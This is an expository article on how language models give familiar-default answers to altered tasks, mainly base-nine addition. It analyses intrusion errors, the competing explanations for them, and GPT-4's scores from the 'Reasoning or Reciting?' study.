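# When Language Models Answer the Familiar Version of a Changed Task: Base-Nine Arithmetic and Similar Tests

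## Familiar and changed versions of a task

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train a large neural network on an enormous body of writing until it predicts well which words come next, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. The prompt is the text that a user gives the model. Language models can add numbers, write programs and solve riddles, but how they do so is much less clear. A model that adds well may have a general method of addition, or only a method for the kind of addition that people usually write down. One way to find out is to change a single condition of a familiar task and examine the answers, especially the wrong ones.

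*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested several models on two-digit additions like 27+62, with instructions to assume that all numbers were in base nine, with digits from 0 to 8. The correct answer is then 100. A model that answers 89 has correctly added the numbers in base ten, which is how nearly everybody would read "27+62". The models did much worse in base nine than in base ten.

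### The sum, column by column

In a place-value system, a digit's value depends on its position. From right to left, the first three places have values of one, ten and a hundred in base ten, and one, nine and eighty-one in base nine. So the numeral 27 in base nine means two nines and seven ones, which is twenty-five.

A quantity stays the same whatever base it is written in. Course notes from the University of Houston illustrate this with six plus seven. Six things and seven things together are always thirteen things. The total is written as 13 in base ten, for one ten and three left over, and as 14 in base nine, for one nine and four left over.

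Carrying is a trade between neighbouring places. CUNY's *Adding and Subtracting in Bases*, a teaching text from the City University of New York, explains it with small blocks: in base seven, seven units trade for one rod and seven rods trade for one flat, while in base twelve it takes twelve. The base is simply the rate of exchange. For 27+62 in base nine the rate is nine, and the work goes like this:

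- Ones: 7+2 is nine. Nine ones trade for a single nine with nothing left over, so write 0 and carry 1.
- Nines: 2+6 is eight, and the carried 1 makes nine. Again everything trades upwards, so write 0 and carry 1.
- Eighty-ones: only the carried 1 is there, so write 1.

In base nine, 27 + 62 = 100. We can check this in decimal. The first number is 2×9 + 7 = 25, the second is 6×9 + 2 = 56, and their sum is 81, which is written as 100 in base nine because it contains one eighty-one, no nines and no ones.

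When the same columns are added in base ten, 7+2 is nine, which is a single digit, so nothing carries. The next column, 2+6, is eight, and the result is 89. This is not a valid number in base nine, which has no digit 9. The answer makes both of the mistakes that a school textbook, Contemporary Mathematics' *Addition and Subtraction in Base Systems*, warns students about in unfamiliar bases: writing a symbol that the base does not have, and using a base-ten rule where it does not apply.

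Someone can mistakenly add in base ten without writing a 9, which is not a digit in base nine. For example, 25+36 is 62 in base nine and 61 in base ten. A check for stray 9s would not catch the wrong answer 61.

### Default, variant and intrusion error

The default is the familiar version of a task, whose conditions people assume when nobody states them. For arithmetic, the default is base ten. A counterfactual variant is the same task with one condition changed, so that the same kind of procedure gives different answers. Addition in base nine is an example.

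Wu and colleagues put this in a compact notation. A task is a function f_w(x). The letter x stands for the input, w for the set of conditions under which the task takes place, and the value of the function is the right answer. (They call w a "world model", a phrase that in other AI research usually means a system's internal picture of its surroundings. Here it is only the list of conditions.) For the sum, f is addition, x is the pair of numerals 27 and 62, and w is the base:

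f_ten(27, 62) = 89

f_nine(27, 62) = 100

Only w differs between the two lines. The digits are the same, and so is the general procedure of lining up the columns, adding from the right, and carrying when a column reaches the base. Here x has to mean the written numerals, because the quantities they represent change with the base.

Some sums can't show whether a model is adding in base nine or base ten. For example, 12+34 is 46 in both bases because no column reaches nine, so a model that ignored the instruction to use base nine would still get it right. A discriminating item is a test question whose right answers under the default and the variant differ, so that f_default(x) ≠ f_variant(x). A sum of two two-digit base-nine numerals is discriminating exactly when some column reaches nine. About 24% of all such pairs fail this condition, so a model that always added in base ten would get nearly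 a quarter of randomly drawn sums right. Wu and colleagues avoided this by keeping, for each unfamiliar base, only the sums whose result differs from the base-ten result.

An intrusion error is a wrong answer to the variant that would be the right answer to the default. For 27+62 in base nine, 89 is an intrusion error, and any other wrong answer, such as 90, is an ordinary error. The definition depends only on the answer, not on how the model reached it.

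Wu and colleagues use "counterfactual" to describe conditions that are less usual than the default, a weaker sense than the everyday one of "contrary to fact". They point out that base-nine addition is hardly a new idea, and they do not try to guarantee that their variants are missing from the text on which models trained. Some of the variants are already in use. Guitarists often lower the bottom string by a tone, and in one established form of chess the knights and bishops may start on each other's squares. On this account, a condition is the default because most written instances of the task assume it. Base ten is the default because it appears in far more text than base nine, although it has no mathematical privilege.

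### The same thing in programs, riddles and pictures

Changing how a programming language numbers items is much like changing the base in arithmetic. Python numbers the items in a list from 0, so the expression `["a", "b", "c"][1]`, which asks for item number 1, gives "b". Wu and colleagues made up a language, ThonPy, which is the same as Python except that lists and strings are numbered from 1, so the same expression gives "a". The numbering can also affect an intermediate step in a longer computation. If a program sorts the words "ab" and "ba" by their character number 1, Python compares the second letters and puts "ba" first, while ThonPy compares the first letters and puts "ab" first. A reader can't tell from the output which numbering the program used without working through the computation.

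Riddles have familiar versions too. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) uses an old one that asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and ride out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is the horse's name. In the changed version he rides out on Monday, which needs no special explanation because Monday is three days after Friday. A reply about a horse called Friday repeats the old solution when the question no longer calls for it.

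In tests with pictures, the familiar version is a fact about the world. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed edited images to models that accept both pictures and text. One image shows a puma with five legs, and the question is how many legs the animal has. The right answer is five, although pumas normally have four.

The notation fits the cowboy riddle and the puma image less well than it fits arithmetic. With 27+62, the input stays the same and a separate instruction changes the conditions. In the riddle and the image, the change is in the input itself, one word or one leg, and the model has to detect it without being told of a new rule. An intrusion error in base nine means that a stated condition had too little effect on the answer, or none. With the puma, it may mean only that the model did not detect the leg.

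### What it is that intrudes

The examples also differ in what the model would have to have stored for the familiar answer to appear.

The puma question requires the least of a model, because "Pumas have four legs" is a single fact that it can produce without counting. This is a stored answer, meaning one reply that goes with one question. The answer to the riddle about the horse called Friday could be another, since the riddle and its solution appear together on many web pages. Wu and colleagues call knowing particular questions in this way "instance memorization".

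But a model could also get the cowboy question wrong out of habit. It might have learned to look for a trick in questions of the form "How is that possible?" Asked about the cowboy who leaves on Monday, it might say that Monday is a horse, an answer it is very unlikely to have copied from the original. It would then be applying a stored solution pattern, a way of tackling problems that look alike, without checking that the pattern suits this problem.

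When a model gets a changed mathematics problem wrong, it can be hard to tell whether it reused a familiar method or recalled a familiar answer. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) makes small edits to competition problems so that the original method no longer works. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three, picked at random, will give a presentation. The chance that the three sit side by side is 1/12, because 10 of the 120 possible groups are consecutive. The edited problem gives the presenters an order and asks for the chance that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must now be in the middle, which cuts the chance to 1/36. A solver could still get 1/12 either by counting groups and ignoring the order or by recalling the answer to the original problem. Huang and colleagues try to separate these cases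 by reading the solutions, distinguishing models that keep the old assumptions, reuse the old technique or give the old answer. These edits go further than a change of base, because they require a new method, whereas base-nine addition needs only the old method with a different number in it.

For the remaining sum, 27+62, a model could in principle have memorized the answer, but it need not have. It could have a stored default routine, which is a procedure that handles any pair of numbers, including pairs the model has never seen, but only under the default condition. Such a routine has carrying at ten built in. A complete table of answers would also count as a routine, and for two-digit numbers it would need only 8,100 entries. Fresh test questions are the usual remedy against memorized answers, but new base-ten sums would not expose a base-ten routine, because a model that has one will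 answer them correctly.

A routine for one base and a procedure for all bases are not perfectly distinct. Contemporary Mathematics teaches addition in base six by having students build a new table of single-digit sums (5+3 is 12, for instance) and then work through the columns exactly as in base ten. Working in columns and carrying apply in any base, but the table is specific to base six. A model could be like a student who knows the column method but has not yet learned the new table.

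### What a test can add to the prompt

Researchers usually include more than the question itself in a prompt. They may add worked examples, called few-shot examples, for the model to read first. In one of their base-eleven prompts, Wu and colleagues work through 25+68 before asking for 59+37. In the worked example, 5+8 is 12 in base eleven, which gives a 2 and a carried 1. Then 2+6+1 is 9, so the sum is 92. For 59+37, the right answer is 95, and the intrusion error would be 96, the base-ten sum.

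They may also ask the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, known as chain of thought. Wu and colleagues do this by adding the words "Let's think step by step". *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reproduces reasoning for 66+50 in base seven that shows two correct methods. One adds column by column: 6+0 is 6, then 6+5 is eleven, which is one seven and four, giving 146. The other converts both numbers to base ten, adds 48 and 35 to get 83, and converts back to 146. The second method does all its adding in base ten, so a correct answer to a variant may show only that the model can add in base ten and convert between bases.

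Intrusion errors are hard to interpret because different computations can produce the same wrong answer. Wu and colleagues describe two functions a model might use for addition. One, ADD, takes the base as an input along with the two numbers, and the other adds only in base ten. A model that has only the base-ten function would answer 89, but so would a model that ran ADD with the base set to ten.

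## From wrong answers to procedures: the rival explanations

Wu and colleagues infer a model's procedure from its scores. They expect a model that adds by a general procedure to do about as well in base nine as in base ten, and one whose procedure works only in base ten to do worse in base nine. Intrusion errors allow a sharper test, because a model that can add only in base ten should fail by giving the base-ten answer. An 89 therefore looks like better evidence of a stored base-ten routine than an 80 or a 101, though how much better depends on what else could produce an 89.

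Education researchers have read wrong answers this way since the 1970s. As *MalruleLib* (2026) recounts, Brown and Burton argued in 1978 that many of a student's errors follow a coherent rule, usually the correct procedure with one small change, and they used such rules to predict new mistakes. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026), which tests AI systems on teaching work, includes a similar exercise. A learner has answered eight subtraction problems, and all eight answers fit one faulty rule, which is to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column and never borrow. For 52−17, this rule gives 45 instead of 35. Two of the problems need no borrowing, and the learner got those right, as the rule predicts. Carelessness would not explain why only those two answers are right. Neither would trouble with zeros, since three of the problems the learner got wrong contain no zero.

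The eight answers together show which rule the learner followed, but not whether the learner never learned to borrow or can borrow and didn't. Distinguishing between these two possibilities is also most of the difficulty in explaining language models' wrong answers.

### Five explanations

Suppose a model does well in base ten, badly in base nine, and answers 89 to 27+62. At least five accounts of what happened deserve a hearing:

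- **Stored default routine.** The model has a procedure or table that adds in base ten and does nothing else.
- **General procedure left at ten.** The model has a parameterized general procedure, meaning one that takes the base as an input, but it runs with the base still at ten.
- **Default plus correction.** The model computes 89 first and then adjusts it towards the base-nine answer. When the adjustment fails, 89 remains.
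- **Conversion.** The model converts to decimal, adds 25 and 56, and converts 81 back, but something goes wrong on the way.
- **Misunderstood instruction.** The model does not take in the words about base nine, or takes them to mean something else.

The stored-routine explanation makes the strongest predictions. The routine always gives the base-ten answer, so it can never produce 100. A model that gets even a third of its discriminating sums right must have something besides this routine. Wu and colleagues accept this and say that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

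A simpler case makes it more plausible that a model could run a general procedure on the wrong setting. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained small transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, on a calculation with two loops. The calculation starts from an odd number n and replaces it with (3n+1)/2 until the result is even, then halves it until it is odd again. Starting from 5 gives 8, then 4, 2 and 1, so the answer is 1. In the networks that read numbers in odd bases, about 70% of the wrong answers were the right answer multiplied by a small power of two, the result of stopping the halving too early. For 5, stopping one step early gives 2. Overall, in more than 90% of failures, the arithmetic was right but a loop ran for the wrong number of steps.

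So a network can carry out the right operations with a wrong setting, and its errors can reveal this. But these were small networks trained on a single task, and they had to work out the loop lengths from the number itself, whereas a language model is told in its prompt to use base nine. The result is a reason to take the second explanation seriously for language models, but it doesn't show that the explanation is likely.

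*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) describes a possible default-plus-correction algorithm for base eight, in which the model adds in base ten and then adjusts the result if the units digits total eight or more. The evidence that models do something like this comes from switching off parts of a model. The adjustment has to use the original numbers as well as the default base-ten answer. For example, 25+36 and 20+41 both have the default answer 61, but the correct base-nine answers are 62 and 61.

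Wu and colleagues raise a similar possibility for music. A musician asked for a note of a melody in an unusual key may recall it in the familiar key and then transpose it. That takes two steps instead of one, and the extra step could explain a lower score. They reply that if a model could find the note directly but transposes anyway, it may be depending on the familiar key. That seems fair, but it is a weaker criticism than saying the model cannot use the new condition at all.

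Conversion counts as general here because it works in any base, even though it adds only in base ten. Wu and colleagues separate changes that a model can undo with a simple mapping back to the default, such as swapped words in a logic puzzle, from changes that affect the operation itself, and they put number bases in the second group. The distinction is not sharp, because conversion also maps the problem back to the default, though with more work. That may be too much work for a model that has to answer at once. When Charton and Narayanan trained small transformers only to convert numbers between bases, just 8 of 108 reached 98% accuracy, and in all 8 cases one base was a multiple of the other. However, their numbers ran up to a trillion, while base nine has only 72 two-digit numerals, few enough for a model to have memorized their values.

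An instruction can fail in two ways. A model may ignore it and answer 89 again, so researchers include a comprehension check, a simpler question such as which number follows 88 in base nine. Or the model may interpret the instruction differently from how the researchers meant it. In *MatheMagic*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) built a test that changes the rules of arithmetic. Under one of their rules, the numbers being added are ordinary decimals and only the result is converted to another base. With base nine, the right answer to 27+62 is then 108, because eighty-nine is one eighty-one, no nines and eight ones. A model that answers 108 to the question from Wu and colleagues has interpreted the instruction in a reasonable way, but not the way they meant it.

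### What the wrong answers to 27+62 suggest

| Answer | A way to reach it | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | 7+2 is 9 and 2+6 is 8, with no carry | Full intrusion |
| 90 | Carry at nine in the units, then write 2+6+1 as 9 | Partial intrusion: the rule for nine in one column, the rule for ten in the next |
| 81 | Add 25 and 56, and stop | Conversion left unfinished |
| 108 | Add in base ten, then write eighty-nine in base nine | Instruction taken to cover only the result |
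| 80 | Write 0 in the units and forget the carry | Slip in base-nine addition |
| 101 | Take 7+2 for ten, so write 1 and carry 1 | Slip in base-nine addition |

None of these readings is certain. A model that used the base-ten rule in the units column and the base-nine rule in the next would write 9, carry nothing, and then write 8. The result is also 89, so a mixture of rules can look like a full intrusion of base ten.

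The answer 90 also has a rival explanation. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave leading models of 2025 ordinary base-ten additions with numbers of up to a hundred digits. One of the two most common types of mistake was to carry when a column added up to 9, or to fail to carry when it added up to 10. The units of 27+62 add up to 9, so a model that ignored the base-nine instruction and made this carrying mistake could also answer 90. Researchers can test this explanation by checking how often the same model makes the mistake in base ten. If it almost never does, but still answers 90 in base nine, the carrying mistake is a poor explanation.

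Although 27+62 serves as an illustration, it is not a very good test question, because both of its columns come to exactly nine, where borderline slips are most likely. A sum like 48+57 works better because each procedure gives a different answer. The right answer in base nine is 116, and the default base-ten answer is 105. Using the rule for nine only in the units gives 106, and using it only in the next column gives 115. Converting both numbers to base ten and adding them, but not converting the result back, gives 96. Adding the numbers as if they were in base ten and then converting the result to base nine gives 126.

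### How far apart the two answers lie

For bases below ten, a formula gives the distance between the right answer and the default answer. It treats both as ordinary decimal numbers, so "100" counts as a hundred even when it is a base-nine numeral.

Number the columns from the right, with the units as column 0. Let x_i and y_i be the two digits in column i, r_i the digit of the correct result, and c_i the carry into that column when we add in base b. Nothing carries into the units, so c_0 = 0. The rule for adding one column is

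x_i + y_i + c_i = r_i + b × c_(i+1)

Multiply each column by its decimal place value, 10^i, and add the columns up. The digits on the left make D, the base-ten sum. The digits on the right make R_b, the base-b answer read as a decimal. Moving the carries to one side leaves

R_b = D + (10−b) × Σ c_i × 10^(i−1), summed over i ≥ 1

In base b, a carry removes b from one column and adds one to the next. When the written answer is read as decimal, that one is worth ten in the column it came from, so each carry raises the answer by 10−b in that column. For 27+62 in base nine, the carry out of the units adds 1 to the decimal sum of 89 and the carry out of the next column adds 10, so the answer is 89+1+10 = 100.

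In base eight each carry adds 2 instead. Ye and colleagues list two kinds of adjustment for base eight, one that changes only the last digit (25+16, where 41 becomes 43) and another that changes both digits (13+35, where 48 becomes 50). By the formula, both adjustments add 2. Two carries add 22, so a model could use "add 22" as a shortcut.

In bases below ten, 10−b is positive and no carry is negative, so the two answers match exactly when nothing carries. This rule fails above base ten. In base eleven, 5+5 is the single digit A, with no carry, but the base-ten answer is 10.

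Now we can count how many sums fail to discriminate. A two-digit numeral in base nine has a first digit from 1 to 8 and a second digit from 0 to 8. Of the 81 possible pairs of units digits, 45 add up to eight or less. Of the 64 pairs of first digits, 28 do. The share of sums with no carry at all is

45/81 × 28/64 = 35/144, or about 24.3%

A model that ignored the base would score 24.3% on a random set of such sums. It would score 0% on a set limited to sums for which the base-ten answer is wrong, like the 1,000 that Wu and colleagues used for each unfamiliar base. O'Brien and colleagues did not filter their test, and ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer on about 20% of it. When given neither a rule nor examples, GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini both scored 19.8%. Nothing in the prompt showed what had changed, so their correct answers were coincidental.

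The same counting gives the size of the gap:

| Carries in base nine | Right answer minus default answer | Share of all two-digit sums |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.3% |
| Out of the units only | 1 | 14.6% |
| Out of the second column only | 10 | 31.3% |
| Out of both columns | 11 | 29.9% |

Partial intrusions can appear only in the last row, because a sum with a single carry has only one place to go wrong, and a model that misses that carry gives the full default answer. So even on a filtered test, only about 39% of the sums can reveal a mixture of rules. A researcher who finds few partial intrusions should first check how many sums allowed one.

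Filtering also discards useful evidence, because the easy items are informative, as they were with the learner's subtractions. On 12+34, a stored routine and a general procedure with its base left at ten both correctly give 46. A model that corrects the base-ten answer might do so when no correction is needed, and answer 47 or 57. A model that converts the numbers to base ten might stop at 42 without converting back. Errors on sums that need no carrying would therefore count against both explanations in which the model simply adds in base ten.

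### Whether the two tests are equally hard

A lower score in base nine is evidence about a model's procedure only if the base-nine test is about as hard as the base-ten test. Wu and colleagues worry that base-nine sums have more digits on average. For two-digit numbers the difference is tiny, since 61% of the sums have three digits in base nine and 60% do in base ten.

Their filter matters more. Every sum in their base-nine test has at least one carry, but they did not filter the base-ten sums, and about 24% of those have none. Of the filtered base-nine sums, 81% have three-digit answers, compared with 60% in base ten. These differences could explain some of the drop in accuracy. Keeping only the base-ten sums that carry would fix this, raising their share of three-digit answers to 79%. It's hard to believe the mismatch explains a fall from near-perfect to near-zero accuracy, but it could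 matter when the gap is small.

Bases may also differ in difficulty for a neural network even when none of them is familiar. Charton and Narayanan trained a separate network for each base from 2 to 57, so no network had a default base. Accuracy was above 99.5% in bases 8 and 16, between 95% and 99% in base 10, about 82% in base 9, and 37% in base 11. Wu and colleagues also found their language models better in bases 8 and 16 than in 9 and 11, and suggested that the first two are more common in training text. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, because Charton and Narayanan's calculation depends on repeated halving, which favours even bases, whereas nothing in the rule for carrying favours them. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) reports that on a related calculation every base reached full accuracy with enough training data, although some needed several times more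 data than others. A network that has finished learning a general procedure should therefore do about as well in every base, but one that has only half learned it could do better in some bases than in others.

### The intrusion share and its baseline

Counting the familiar answers among the errors avoids part of this problem, since a harder test should produce more errors of every kind. The intrusion share is the fraction of wrong answers on discriminating items that are intrusion errors:

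intrusion share = (wrong answers equal to the default answer) / (all wrong answers)

A count of intrusion errors, meaning wrong answers that match the default answer, needs a baseline because a slip can produce the default answer by accident. Slips fall close to the right answer, and so does the default answer, so accidental matches are more common than the one in 200 we would expect if wrong answers were spread evenly over the numbers up to 200. For 25+36, the right answer in base nine is 62 and the default answer is 61, so anyone who miscounts by one in the units has a fair chance of giving the default answer without having thought of base ten. The two answers differ by just 1 in about 19% of the sums on a filtered test.

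Bie and colleagues found that borderline carries and misaligned numbers accounted for 88% of the errors made by Claude Opus 4.1, 63% of those made by GPT-5 and 92% of those made by Gemini 2.5 Pro, three of the models they tested. Ordinary mistakes therefore follow patterns, and a baseline that ignores those patterns will be too low.

One simple way to estimate how many intrusions are slips is to count the answers that miss the correct one by the same distance in the opposite direction. For 25+36 that means counting 63s as well as 61s, and for 27+62 counting 111s as well as 89s. This method assumes that slips raise the answer as often as they lower it, but forgotten carries always lower it. Another method is to report the share of intrusions separately for each size of gap between the correct answer and the familiar one. If intrusions were mostly slips, they should be common where the gap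 is 1 and nearly absent where it is 11.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A model answers 200 discriminating sums and gets 80 wrong, and 44 of the wrong answers equal the default answer. The intrusion share is 44/80, or 55%. Suppose that a slip lands on the default answer 10% of the time. If s is the number of errors that really come from base-ten addition, then

44 = s + 0.10 × (80 − s)

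which gives s = 40. Half of the errors come from base-ten addition, slightly less than the raw share. In general the corrected share is (I − q)/(1 − q), where I is the raw share and q is the chance rate for slips.

A second invented model gets only 10 of the 200 sums wrong, 8 of them with the default answer. Its intrusion share is 80%, higher than the first model's, even though it gave the base-ten answer on only 4% of the sums, compared with 22% for the first model. A high share with few errors may just mean that the model has stopped making slips, so the share is hard to interpret without the error rate.

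### Two procedures with the same wrong answers

The main difficulty remains even with a perfect baseline, because a stored base-ten routine and a general procedure with its base left at ten give the same answer for all 5,184 pairs of two-digit numerals. No number of base-nine questions will separate them if we record only that the wrong answers are base-ten answers. An intrusion share of 100% would be strong evidence that the model added in base ten, but not evidence about whether it could have added in another base.

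A general procedure that always runs in base ten behaves like a stored base-ten routine, so the two explanations differ only if something can change the base, such as a clearer prompt, a few worked examples or a little training. With that help, a model with a general procedure should improve quickly and in many bases, while a model with only a stored routine would have to learn each base more or less from scratch.

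Wu and colleagues suspect that people would also do worse in unfamiliar bases under time pressure. They borrow a distinction from linguistics between competence, what someone is able to do, and performance, what they do on a given occasion, and they suppose that people have the competence. A model that answers 89 might have it too. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* describes models whose accuracy on sums in unusual bases rose by up to 60% when the experimenters made their reasoning begin with a word such as "Okay", which led to longer reasoning with more checking. Since one word can't teach a model to add in base seven, those models already had some usable method that they were not using, although it may have been conversion rather than a general procedure for adding.

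Four kinds of evidence could do better than a count of 89s.

Partial intrusions, which are answers that mix base-nine and base-ten steps, are the easiest evidence to collect. An answer of 106 to the base-nine sum 48+57, for example, results from carrying at nine in the units column but at ten in the next. A stored base-ten routine can't produce this answer alone, and neither can a general procedure that sets the base once for the whole sum. The answer could come from a procedure that looks up the base in each column, or from a base-ten default that was only half corrected. Partial intrusions are therefore good evidence against a stored routine acting alone, but they do little to distinguish the remaining explanations.

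A more decisive test is whether practice in one base transfers to another. Suppose a model is trained on sums in base seven and then tested in base nine. If it has one procedure with a place for the base, practice in using that place should help in every base. If it has a separate routine for each base, practice in seven should do little for nine. When the network in Charton and Narayanan's looping calculation learned a new loop length, it became nearly perfect at once on all the numbers that needed that length, as though it already had the procedure and lacked only the value. Networks can learn to take the base as an input. In *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026), small transformers trained to pick out a digit of a number in a given base were 99.8% accurate on combinations of number and base that they had not seen. But training changes the model, so a success may show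 how the model works after the training rather than how it worked when it answered 89.

How common a particular sum is could also matter. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work by Razeghi and colleagues, who found that models calculate better with numbers that appear often in their training text. If the wrong answers come from something like a table of remembered sums, a model should be more likely to give the base-ten answer, such as 89 for 27+62, when the sum is common. A general procedure still set to base ten should not produce this difference, but neither should a stored routine that adds column by column, so only a positive result would be informative. Comparing common and rare bases would be less useful, because a more common base should help under almost any explanation. The model would have had more practice both in adding in that base and in following instructions to use it.

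The most direct evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers change a model's internal activity during a calculation and see whether the answer changes. On the general-procedure account, some part of that activity represents the base, so replacing "ten" with "nine" there should change an answer of 89 to 100, and 105 to 116. On the stored-routine account, there is no separate representation of the base to replace. On the default-plus-correction account, disabling the correction in a model that correctly answers 100 should change its answer back to 89.

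## Experiments that compare accuracy on familiar and changed tasks

Wu and colleagues tested four commercial models from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2. They could not intervene on the models' internal activity because they did not have the models themselves, so they sent questions and scored the answers. Open models, which anyone can download and take apart, followed instructions so badly in early trials that the researchers often could not find an answer in the output. The four models are long superseded, and the scores below do not describe current ones. The study, which came out in its final form in 2024, is the founding work on this question, and later researchers have reused its arithmetic problems and its argument.

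### Two-digit sums in five bases

For each of the bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16, the researchers drew 1,000 sums of two-digit numbers. Outside base ten, every sum was a discriminating item, so a model that could add only in base ten would score zero. The prompt named the base and listed its digits. Each model answered every sum twice, once directly and once after the words "Let's think step by step".

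GPT-4 was the strongest of the four. Its scores were:

| Base | Sums answered directly | Sums with written reasoning | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 100.0% |

The study's best-known result is GPT-4's drop from 100% in base ten to 23.4% in base nine. It is a coincidence that a model ignoring the base would score a similar 24.3% on unfiltered sums, because the filter had removed the sums such a model would get right. GPT-4 correctly answered 234 base-nine sums that a base-ten routine gets wrong, so it must have had some ability besides that routine. The other models had much less of this ability, with GPT-3.5 scoring 6.6% in base nine, PaLM-2 2.2% and Claude 0.2%, although each scored at least 98% in base ten.

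Written reasoning helped GPT-4 in three of the unfamiliar bases and hurt it badly in base eight. Zhu, Xue and colleagues (2023) offer a likely reason in *Large Language Models can Learn Rules*, which tested a slightly later GPT-4 on the same kind of sums. They found that models asked to reason step by step without a worked example tend to convert the numbers to decimal, add them and convert back, and that the extra multiplications and divisions cause mistakes. If GPT-4 already had a fairly good direct way of adding in base eight, converting would have replaced it with a worse one. Its direct method was poor in base nine, so converting could do little harm there.

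### What the comprehension check can rule out

For the comprehension check, Wu and colleagues gave the models 200 numbers in each base and asked which number comes next. Half of the numbers ended in the base's highest digit, so adding one requires a carry (in base nine, 100 comes after 88). The other half ended in 0, where adding one works as it does in base ten.

With this design, a model that ignores the base-nine instruction and counts in base ten gets the first half wrong and the second half right, so it scores 50%. Claude scored 47.5% and PaLM-2 scored 53.5%. Both may have ignored the base altogether, in which case their near-zero scores on the sums are poor evidence about how they add. This applies even to Claude's two correct answers in 1,000, which are almost exactly what a stored base-ten routine would produce.

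GPT-4's 90% is more informative. GPT-4 got 20 questions wrong, and even if all 20 were among the 100 with a carry, it got 80 of those right. A model that misunderstood the instruction one time in five, and otherwise added perfectly, would score about 80% on the sums. GPT-4 scored 23.4%, so misunderstanding can explain only a small part of the drop in accuracy.

But the prompt for the check told the model to count through the few preceding numbers and complete the sequence, whereas the prompt for directly answered sums suggested no method. GPT-4 could therefore pass the check by using the base when told how, and still add in base ten. Passing makes it unlikely that GPT-4 misunderstood the instruction, but it doesn't show whether wrong sums came from a stored base-ten routine or from a general addition procedure applied in the wrong base.

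Other tasks in the study have weaker checks. In one task, the model must say where objects stand in a room after the researchers redefine north, south, east and west. To pass the check, it only has to state the new directions, which it can copy from the prompt. For ThonPy, the invented language that numbers items from 1, the check is a short program such as `"qrstu"[4]`, which gives "u" in Python and "t" in ThonPy. GPT-4 got 78.1% of these right when answering directly and 90.9% with written reasoning. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that running even a short program takes more than understanding the rule, so these scores may understate how well GPT-4 understood it.

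### Longer sums and worked examples

The researchers also gave GPT-4 longer sums, and separately showed it up to 16 worked examples before a two-digit sum. It wrote out its reasoning in every case:

| Sums | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits, no examples | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Three digits, no examples | 56.8% | 32.2% | 87.1% | 24.2% | 33.2% |
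| Four digits, no examples | 24.0% | 14.6% | 83.4% | 8.9% | 9.1% |
| Two digits, 1 example | 97.3% | 48.1% | 99.7% | 25.7% | 49.1% |
| Two digits, 4 examples | 99.4% | 79.7% | 99.9% | 68.4% | 70.6% |
| Two digits, 16 examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

Accuracy falls much more slowly in base ten than in the other bases as the numbers get longer. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign of memorization, because length should matter little if a model remembers the answers. This is the weakest inference in the study, because there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, far too many for a model to have learned each sum from text. An 83.4% score must therefore come from some kind of procedure.

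The slow decline in base ten can also be explained without memory. If a model gets each column right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets an n-digit sum right with probability p^n. In base nine, GPT-4's two-digit score gives p = √0.386, or about 0.62, which predicts about 15% for four digits. GPT-4 scored 14.6%, although the prediction for three digits, 24%, is too low. In base ten, the two-digit score gives p = 0.99 and predicts 96% for four digits, but accuracy fell further, to 83.4%. GPT-4's higher reliability per column in base ten is enough to make accuracy fall more slowly than in base nine as sums get longer.

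In base nine, 16 worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy from 38.6% to 88.4%. In base eight, a single example raised it from 60.2% to 97.3%. Accuracy rose in all four unfamiliar bases, as we would expect if the model has a general procedure for addition and needs help to use it. A model with only a base-ten routine could hardly learn addition in four new bases from a few lines of text.

A less generous explanation is that GPT-4 followed the layout shown in the examples and looked up the single-digit sums it needed. Each example demonstrates the column method and states two of these sums, for example 5+8 = 12 in base eleven. Base nine has only 45 different single-digit sums, so 16 examples could supply up to 32 of them. Even if GPT-4 did this, it would still be carrying at nine, which a base-ten routine can't do.

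Wu and colleagues stress instead that a gap remained and that adding more examples helped less and less. This is a fair description of base nine, where going from 8 examples to 16 added 2.6 points. In base 11 the same step added 7.3 points, and the scores had not clearly levelled off. In bases 11 and 16, the model also did worse with one example than with none. The researchers guess that this happened because these bases use letters as digits.

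### Why common bases did better

GPT-4's direct answers were most accurate in base 8, followed by base 16, with bases 11 and 9 well behind. Closeness to ten does not explain this order, since it would put bases 9 and 11 first. The number of single-digit sums does not explain it either, since there are 36 in base 8, 45 in base 9, 66 in base 11 and 136 in base 16, which would put base 16 last. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so web text contains far more of them than of bases 9 and 11. Wu and colleagues conclude that practice with a particular base matters, which it should not for a procedure that treats the base as just another input.

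However, the base-16 result is weaker evidence for an effect of familiarity than it seems. About 86% of pairs of two-digit numerals in base 16 contain at least one letter, and a sum like 3A+52 cannot be read as base 10. The share is 33% in base 11 and zero in base 9. The direct scores in these three bases (63.0%, 38.4% and 23.4%) fall in the same order, so a visible reminder of the unusual base might explain them as well as familiarity does. The advantage of base 16 also disappears on four-digit sums, where GPT-4 did better in base 9, and with 16 worked examples. The comparison between bases 8 and 9 doesn't have the problem of letters, and their digit tables are nearly the same size. GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9.

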